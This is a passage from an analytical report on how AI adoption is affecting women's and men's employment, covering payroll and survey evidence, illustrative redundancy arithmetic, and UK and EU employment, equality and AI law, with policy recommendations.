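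Men's line is so steep partly because it starts at −4.9% at the bottom of the scale, and chatbots are unlikely to have caused the fall in manual employment. Axios' *It's a woman's economy now* (2026) reports that employment in construction and manufacturing was flat or falling over the previous year, and that the US immigration crackdown pushed many men out of the workforce.

The biggest difficulty is that Smith's comparison of two periods can't show whether the gap opened before or after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The midpoints of the two periods are mid-2018 and autumn 2024, and about 70% of the time between them had passed before ChatGPT's release. If the gap already existed in early 2023, the pandemic would be a better explanation than AI.

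### Payroll records of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), tracks monthly employment using records of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms that use ADP, the largest American payroll company. The August 2026 update found no widespread job losses. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had grown by about 4% since November 2022, compared with about 6% across the whole sample.

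Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously be concentrated in the same occupations.

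Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halved, from 18 percentage points to 9, when they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. It may also be that AI is best at what colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

The pandemic complicates this study too. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to unexposed ones by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise, and the other 17 came after November 2022, when relative employment was back to roughly its pre-pandemic level.

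### How young women and young men compare

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, last updated on 21 October 2026, has separate figures for women and men. The table covers workers aged 22 to 25.

| Change in employment | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth, per year since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 points |
| Least exposed fifth, per year since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 points |
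| Most exposed fifth, past year | −5.4% | −3.1% | 2.3 points |
| Least exposed fifth, past year | −3.6% | +1.1% | 4.7 points |

Young women also hold more of the exposed jobs. The most exposed fifth of occupations employs 43.8% of them and 32.4% of young men. (The shares exceed a fifth because the researchers count occupations equally, and the exposed ones employ more people.)

Differences in occupation don't seem to explain most of the overall gap in growth between young women's and men's employment, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, writes that they do. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employ 65% of young women and 50.5% of young men, a difference of 14.5 points. Men's employment grew 5.2 points a year faster in the least exposed fifth than in the most exposed. If growth in the other fifths was between these two rates, women's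 different mix of occupations slowed their growth by at most about 0.75 points a year (14.5% of 5.2). Even at the same level of exposure, women's employment grew 1.4 to 2 points a year more slowly than men's.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab makes the narrower claim that the part of the gap *related to AI* comes mainly from the mix of occupations, and this fits the figures better. Something else is slowing young women's employment at these firms, both in jobs that AI can do and in jobs it can hardly do.

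Women and men at the same level of exposure often do different work. In the most exposed fifth, men are more concentrated in technical jobs such as software development. So the gap within each fifth doesn't show that employers treat women and men in the same job differently.

The payroll sample may also make young women's prospects look worse than they are. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with a national survey for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, the gap in employment growth between the fifths of jobs most and least exposed to AI was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the survey, and the survey gap could have been due to chance. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, but very different results for education, health and public administration. In those sectors, exposed jobs for young people did slightly worse than others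 in the payroll data and much better in the survey. Women hold most of the jobs in health and education, so this discrepancy affects estimates for women more than for men. Changes to the survey's weights may explain part of it.

These results are hard to reconcile with Smith's, where the gap between men's and women's growth widened steeply with exposure. One possible explanation is that Smith's comparison starts in 2017–19 and Stanford's in November 2022, so a gap that opened during the pandemic would appear only in Smith's. Age may also explain some of the difference, because Smith included workers of all ages, and the job prospects of a 55-year-old secretary may have changed very differently from those of a 23-year-old graduate.

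### Job advertisements and firms that adopt AI

If AI were reducing demand for exposed workers, firms should also be advertising fewer exposed jobs. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tested this in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). Advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to those for other occupations, but the fall began before ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. In exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior jobs moved roughly in parallel.

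This counts against the Stanford explanation, but less than it seems to. The New York economists sorted jobs by the level given in the advertisement, while the Stanford economists sorted workers by age. A firm can advertise a junior job and hire a 35-year-old for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

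The New York study can't report results by sex because its data cover vacancies rather than workers. Researchers could weight each occupation's advertisements by the share of women in that occupation, but this would only capture differences that arise because women and men work in different occupations.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which King's College London announced in October, compares firms that adopt AI with firms that don't across 41 countries. It found that adopting firms grew by recruiting senior staff at the expense of junior staff. Senior employment at these firms rose by 6.7% over five years and junior employment fell by 3%, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026).

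The headline results are by seniority, not sex, but a rough calculation shows what they could mean for women. Suppose a firm has 100 senior staff, 40 of them women, and 100 juniors, 50 of them women. If the results apply equally to women and men at each level, the number of women rises by 1.3% and the number of men by 2.3%. Women's share of the workforce falls from 45% to 44.8%. A shift towards senior staff on this scale would therefore barely change women's overall share of jobs, but it could do more harm later if fewer women get the junior jobs that lead to promotion.

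Danish records show the opposite pattern for total employment. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that hadn't adopted it, taking each group's earlier growth into account. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11% further behind its earlier growth than employment at the other firms. The shortfall came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people, especially in exposed occupations. Pay didn't change.

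Slower hiring is consistent with Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that Danish workers' earnings and hours had not suffered, since it harms people looking for work but not existing employees. Bonin and colleagues break the effect down by firm size and occupation. To learn how it affected women, they would need to know whom the small firms would otherwise have hired.

### Why women are gaining most of the new jobs

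*Who runs the labor market?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that women accounted for 158,000 of the 162,000 jobs that the American economy added in August 2026, or 98%. These figures seem to contradict the idea that women are losing out. The percentage is so high because it compares net changes. Many men also started jobs that month, but nearly as many left or lost them. If men's employment had fallen by 4,000 instead of rising by 4,000, women's share of the net gain would have been above 100%.

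However, the trend began before August. Mathis (2026) reports in *Men are losing ground in the job market. But are women gaining?* that women had outnumbered men in the workforce for eight months in a row, the longest run since 2010. Men's employment fell by 142,000 between February 2025 and February 2026, according to Axios.

The main reason is health care, which has grown quickly and employs mostly women. Home health aides score only 1.14 on Smith's scale and medical assistants 1.54. Women can therefore gain more jobs than men overall while men gain faster in the most exposed occupations. Suppose care work employs 80 women and 20 men, and office work employs 60 women and 40 men. If care work grows by 10% for both sexes, and office work grows by 10% for men and not at all for women, women gain eight jobs in total and men gain six.

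The two sets of figures also cover different periods and measure different things. Smith compared the years before the pandemic with 2023 to mid-2026, which leaves out the August jump. Monthly payroll figures count jobs, whereas the household survey that Smith used counts people, so a woman who takes a second part-time job raises only the payroll figure.

This matters because women are more likely than men to hold several jobs. According to Semafor, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, warned that the August hiring may have been concentrated in low-paid, insecure work. More jobs for women should ease worries about mass unemployment among them, but less so if the daughters of secretaries can find work only as home health aides on lower pay.

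All the employment figures by sex here are American. Britain may differ, since women there are only modestly more exposed than men.

### Whether the harm is greatest where disadvantages meet

Seo and Chung expect AI to affect women and men most differently where the four dimensions they describe intersect. Smith's results by education come closest to supporting this. Each extra point of exposure widened the gap between men's and women's growth by 18.3 points among people with at most a high school diploma, by 9.6 points among those with some college, and by almost nothing among college graduates.

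Education isn't one of the four dimensions, but people without degrees hold more of the low-paid jobs that Seo and Chung count among outsider jobs. The results fit the stronger version of their claim, that one disadvantage makes another worse rather than just adding to it. Less education and more exposure went together with slower growth only for women, while men with the least education had the largest gains. But retirement and rising qualifications could produce the same pattern, so it is not yet strong evidence for the claim.

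The Stanford figures for young workers mostly fit the weaker version. The extra loss that goes with being both a woman and in an exposed job is

(women exposed − women unexposed) − (men exposed − men unexposed)

Since November 2022, young women's employment has fallen by 4.5% a year in jobs more exposed to AI and grown by 1.3% a year in less exposed jobs, a gap of 5.8 points. Young men's employment has fallen by 2.5% a year in more exposed jobs and grown by 2.7% a year in less exposed ones, a gap of 5.2 points, so the gap is only 0.6 points larger for women. In the past year, the gap was smaller for young women, at 1.8 points (−5.4% against −3.6%), than for young men, at 4.2 points (−3.1% against +1.1%). Young women have had slower employment growth than young men in both groups of jobs, and more of them work in exposed jobs. These disadvantages add up, but neither seems to have made the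 other much worse.

Another result offers some support for the stronger version. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed workers fell behind up to the age of 30, not just 25. They suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. If that is right, an experienced receptionist is in a weaker position than an experienced accountant, and receptionists are more likely to be women. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't report this result by sex.

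Neither dataset covers the rest of Seo and Chung's framework. Payroll records don't show who looks after children, who uses a chatbot or whose manager disapproves of using one. Contract type also gets little attention, although the Stanford results were similar when part-time and temporary workers were added.

The household survey also records working hours and children at home, so Smith's analysis could be repeated for mothers and for women without children. This would test whether caring for children makes exposure more harmful. But splitting 480 occupations by sex, education and parenthood would leave very few people in each group, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the survey very noisy even when they divided workers only by age and occupation. Sorting the occupations into three or four bands of exposure would give larger groups, but women and men in the same band would again be doing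 different jobs.

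## What the report asks of developers, employers and governments

Employers and AI companies hold much of the information that the employment studies lack, such as who has learned to use AI at work and whose jobs have been cut. Seo and Chung end with questions whose answers could provide some of it, rather than with costed proposals. They also want the state to take an active role in sharing AI's risks and benefits, but they don't specify in their executive summary whether that means taxes, training or something else.

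The table groups the questions under Seo and Chung's four themes. The last two columns suggest who could answer them and how.

| Theme | Questions | Who could answer | Useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and investment | Who gets the money, who takes part in decisions, who supplies the data and work behind the models, and how do companies define success? | Investors and AI companies | Funding by founders' sex, staff by sex and seniority, contracts for data work, product tests |
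| Use and implementation | What stops women using AI, and which biases grow when it helps to hire or appraise? | Employers and software suppliers | Chatbot accounts, paid training hours, scores and decisions by sex |
| Governance, accountability and voice | Can laws and unions deal with the harms, and does anyone track effects by sex? | Governments, regulators and unions | Tribunal claims, consultation records, posts closed by sex |
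| Outputs | Who gains, who bears the costs, and does automating care lower its pay and status? | Statistics agencies, tax authorities and councils | Pay records linked to firms' use of AI, fees and required qualifications in care |

Women held about 30% of AI jobs worldwide in 2022, up four percentage points from 2016, according to the ILO. At that rate, they would hold half of them in about 2052.

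Success is harder to define because companies choose their own measures. A firm that judges a payroll tool by hours saved may call it a success even if the remaining clerks spend their days correcting its errors. In *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor’s AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026), GLA Economics, the London regional government's economics team, suggests counting effects on workers as well as productivity.

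Employers could learn a lot about the barriers women face from their own records, for example by checking whether part-time staff get fewer chatbot accounts or hours of training. But they would have to ask staff why some don't use the tools. GLA Economics reports that in a survey of Londoners in May and June 2026, 44% of employees said nobody had consulted them before decisions about AI at work. The survey's 1,227 respondents were probably more interested in AI than most people, since 83% had used it in the previous six months.

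### Tracking who loses work

Suppose a firm employs 100 administrators, 80 of them women, and 100 engineers, 20 of them women. It brings in AI and dismisses 30% of the administrators and 5% of the engineers, choosing women and men at the same rate within each group.

| | Women employed | Women dismissed | Men employed | Men dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Engineers | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
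| Whole firm | 100 | 25 | 100 | 10 |

A manager who checked each department separately would see no difference between women and men. Across the firm, women lose two and a half times as many jobs. The whole gap comes from occupational segregation:

gap = (80% − 20%) × (30% − 5%) = 15 percentage points

A gap of this size between 100 women and 100 men would rarely arise by chance. In a firm with 10 of each, the same gap would be two or three women against one man, which is too few to mean much. Learning anything from small firms' records would require pooling them.

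The problem wouldn't be visible in the firm's gender pay gap either. If administrators earn £14 an hour and engineers £28, women's average pay is 33% below men's before the dismissals and 32% below afterwards, because so many of the lowest-paid women have left. British employers have to publish their pay gaps only if they have at least 250 employees. The government introduced voluntary action plans for closing pay gaps in April 2026, according to VinciWorks' *Employment Rights Act 2025 implementation timeline*.

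Counting dismissals would miss any posts the firm cut by not replacing administrators who leave. If 10% left each year, it could shed the 30 posts this way in three to four years. Organisations that took part in London's consultations described this as a "hidden labour market contraction". To detect it, the firm would need to record how many posts it closes and how many people it hires, by sex, and include temporary staff and freelancers.

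### What the firm would have to justify

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a practice that applies to everyone is unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The employer need not have intended the harm. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants don't have to explain why the disadvantage arises.

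A woman who lost her job as an administrator would point out that the firm dismissed 25% of its women and 10% of its men. The firm would answer that she should compare herself only with other administrators, among whom it dismissed 30% of both women and men. Tribunals are supposed to consider everyone the practice affects, whether it helps or harms them, so the right comparison depends largely on what the practice was. If the directors decided for the whole firm where AI would replace people, it is hard to argue against comparing all staff. If each department cut its own budget independently, the firm has a better argument for the narrower comparison.

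If the tribunal accepts the wider comparison, the firm needs a legitimate aim, such as matching its staff to the work that remains. Saving money isn't enough by itself, although courts accept that an employer may need to keep its spending within its income. The firm would also need evidence that the software does the work of 30 administrators, and a supplier's forecast would be weak support for dismissing people now. It would also have to explain why it couldn't achieve its aim with less harm, for instance by seeking voluntary redundancies or retraining administrators for other vacancies in the firm.

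A firm that had considered those options and kept a record could well win, because the Act allows automation that mainly affects women if the employer can justify it. The Act also relies on somebody bringing a claim. If a firm cut the posts by not replacing people who left, there would be no dismissed administrator to bring one.

The public sector equality duty also requires public bodies to have due regard to equality when they make decisions. A council that plans to cut posts must consider the likely effect on women before it chooses which ones, though it can still go ahead. Private firms have this duty only when they carry out public functions. The duty is perhaps most useful for care, because councils must consider equality when they decide how to buy home visits from private companies.

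The Act does less to stop women's work being undervalued. A woman can claim equal pay with a man who does a different job of equal value, but normally only if they have the same employer. So a home-care worker at a private company usually can't claim equal pay with the council's refuse collectors.

### Consultation and dismissal

On 6 April 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum award for failing to consult on collective redundancies. Employers must consult workers' representatives when they plan 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days, so the firm in the example would have to consult. If it didn't, a tribunal could award each affected employee up to 180 days' gross pay, up from 90, according to Taylor Wessing's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). For 35 people on £100 a day, the maximum rises from £315,000 to £630,000. Blake Morgan's *Employment Rights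 Act 2025 implementation for 2026* says the increase was meant to stop employers from "pricing in" the cost of ignoring the duty.

Consultation has to cover ways of avoiding the dismissals, so a union can ask for retraining. But the employer doesn't have to break the planned redundancies down by sex. It also doesn't have to count fixed-term contracts that end on their normal date, so it could let 30 temporary clerks' contracts expire without consulting anyone.

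From January 2027 employees will qualify for protection against unfair dismissal after six months instead of two years, which will help some temporary clerks. Hill Dickinson's *Employment Rights Act 2025 tracker* also lists the removal of the cap on compensation. The end of a fixed-term contract counts as a dismissal, so a clerk whose employer doesn't renew a nine-month contract could bring a claim, though a genuinely self-employed freelancer couldn't. The reform also makes employees more expensive to dismiss, which might lead cautious firms to use more freelancers.

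How well equipped unions are for AI depends partly on whether they have members in the offices it affects. The Act made it simpler for unions to gain recognition from employers. That may help clerical workers in firms without a union, but they would still have to organise before the firm made its decisions about AI.

### Automated decisions about applicants and staff

Other laws cover software that makes decisions about people. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on significant decisions that involve no meaningful human judgement. Firms used to need a particular ground, such as explicit consent, to make these decisions. Since February 2026 they have been able to make them more freely, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

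This would help an applicant whom software rejects automatically. It would do little for one whom a recruiter rejects after properly considering a low AI score, because a person has then made the decision. It also gives applicants no right to see how the same system scored others, so a woman might learn that she scored 62 but not that similar men scored 65.

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. At work, according to Forkast, these include tools for sorting CVs, screening candidates, monitoring performance and allocating tasks. Developers will have to check their training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to tell staff before using a high-risk system on them and assign someone to oversee it.

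These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them later, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If routine retraining doesn't count as a substantial modification, a firm could continue the vicious cycle that Seo and Chung describe by retraining an old hiring tool on its own biased decisions without coming under the new rules.

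The amendment also makes it easier for companies to use sensitive personal data to look for bias, though Orrick notes that it doesn't require them to look. EU law counts ethnicity as sensitive data but not sex, so the change is more useful for checking how a system treats black women, for example, than for comparing all women with all men.

The AI Act will affect British employers mainly if they use such systems in the EU. In both the UK and the EU, these rules cover AI that makes decisions about workers but not AI that does their work. The EU's high-risk rules would apply if the firm in the example used software to rank its administrators for dismissal, but not if it bought software to do their filing and then dismissed 30 of them at random.

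### Who gains and who pays

The 35 dismissals save the firm about £1 million a year before it pays for the software, assuming the wages in the example and 1,800 hours a year per worker. The money could go to shareholders, to customers through lower prices or to the remaining staff. The dismissed workers bear most of the cost, along with the state if it pays them benefits.

The firm's accounts and payroll could show roughly where the money went, but not what happened to the people who left. To find that out, a statistics agency would have to link tax records to data on which employers had adopted AI, then compare the later earnings of women and men from the same occupation. A similar comparison could answer Seo and Chung's question about care if councils recorded the fees they paid and the qualifications they required before and after a provider adopted AI.

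### What the ILO, the OECD and London recommend

The ILO and the OECD have published broad recommendations for women and men. London's AI and Jobs Taskforce, which the Mayor set up in 2026, made three recommendations that were more specific, and the Mayor accepted all of them in July.

| | Main recommendations | Attention to women |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | Reduce occupational segregation, widen women's access to skills and AI jobs, and involve workers in introducing AI | Women are the main subject |
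| OECD | Monitor effects by sex, make training inclusive, bring more women into technology, check discrimination law for gaps, and use AI to find human bias | Clerical women without degrees, alongside men without degrees in jobs at high risk of automation |
| London Taskforce | An early-warning system, a partnership to redesign work, and a scheme to help young people prove their skills | Women are overrepresented among the workers it considers vulnerable, but the scheme is for young people |

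The ILO gives more weight to occupational segregation, which explains the whole gap in the redundancy example. If each department had employed 50 women and 50 men, women and men would have lost the same number of jobs, but the firm would still have dismissed 35 people. Desegregation would also come too late for a receptionist whose employer is buying the software this year.

The OECD suggests using AI to find bias. This idea has some support from the experiment in which a commercial interview tool scored women higher than recruiters did. Employers would still have to check each tool, because other models gave women lower scores in male-dominated occupations.

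London has done the most to identify who may need help. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation, combined occupations' exposure to AI with their workers' capacity to adapt, measured by savings, transferable skills, the availability of other local jobs and the age of the workforce. About 600,000 Londoners work in occupations with higher exposure and lower capacity to adapt. They are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, tend to earn less than the London average and are disproportionately women.

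The index's four measures don't include caring responsibilities. A clerk who has to collect a child from school at three can't take every job that her skills and location would otherwise allow, so the index may overstate how easily some women could change jobs. Londoners at a workshop for the Taskforce asked for the early-warning system to include carers, whom ordinary data tend to miss.

Most of the new money is for groups other than the vulnerable workers. The Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026) announced £18 million for young people's careers and training, as well as £12 million to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. The largest part of the £18 million is £10.5 million for about 6,000 young people who aren't in work, education or training, which is about £1,750 each. Spending the same amount on each of the 600,000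 vulnerable workers would cost just over £1 billion.

The Mayor has limited powers here. Employment law, welfare and taxation were outside the Taskforce's remit, so it asked the national government to test incentives for employers that invest in helping their workers adapt. It also wants London to keep part of the public money saved when people find work. These ideas come closest to the sharing of risks and benefits that Seo and Chung want from the state. Wright (2026) reports in *Can London get the best of AI while coping with its danger* that the early-warning dashboard is due in the New Year.

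### Whether retraining and bias audits work

Retraining has a reasonable record for people out of work. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes. The average effect on employment was close to zero in the short term but grew after two or three years, especially for programmes that taught skills. Women benefited more than men. This is encouraging for clerks who lose their jobs, but all these programmes came before ChatGPT, so some of the skills they taught may now be worth less.

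The content of the training matters too. The Institute for the Future of Work found that pay in London was more strongly linked to human expertise than to AI skills alone, so a short course on using chatbots may not raise an administrator's wages much. It also found that demand had recently shifted towards care and other work with people. Clerks may find it fairly easy to move into those jobs but still end up earning less.

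The evidence on bias audits is less encouraging. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covered, but the law lets employers judge that themselves, so outsiders can't tell.

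The audits must compare how often the tool selects women and men and people of different ethnic groups, but employers don't have to correct a gap. An overall comparison could miss biases that run in opposite directions, like those in the Bocconi study. Audits would probably do more good if the law required results for each occupation and made employers act on them.

### Whether help should depend on sex

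Critics can object that support for women would miss men who face the same risk. In the redundancy example, a retraining scheme for women would reach 25 of the 35 people who lost their jobs but leave out six male administrators in the same position as their female colleagues. A scheme for administrators would reach 30 people, including 24 of the 25 women. The five people left out would all be engineers, who may find new work more easily.

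The scheme for administrators is better on these numbers, and it avoids a legal difficulty. British employers may favour a disadvantaged sex in training only if doing so is proportionate, and excluding men who had lost the same job would be hard to justify.

Sex still matters, because women and men in the same occupation can differ in their hours, caring duties and experience of AI, and a scheme that looks neutral may suit one sex better. If the course took place in the evening, 12 of the 24 women and five of the six men might finish it. An organiser who recorded only the total, 17 out of 30, might blame the teaching. Recording results by sex would give the organiser a reason to ask about the timetable, and they could try running the course during the day or paying for childcare.

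Seo and Chung ask whether anyone is tracking gendered effects, which doesn't commit them to helping only women. The OECD also wants governments to monitor outcomes by sex, and it names groups of both women and men who may need support. Offering help by occupation and checking the results by sex would meet most of the objection, although numbers this small would need pooling across several courses before anyone could trust a difference between women's and men's results.
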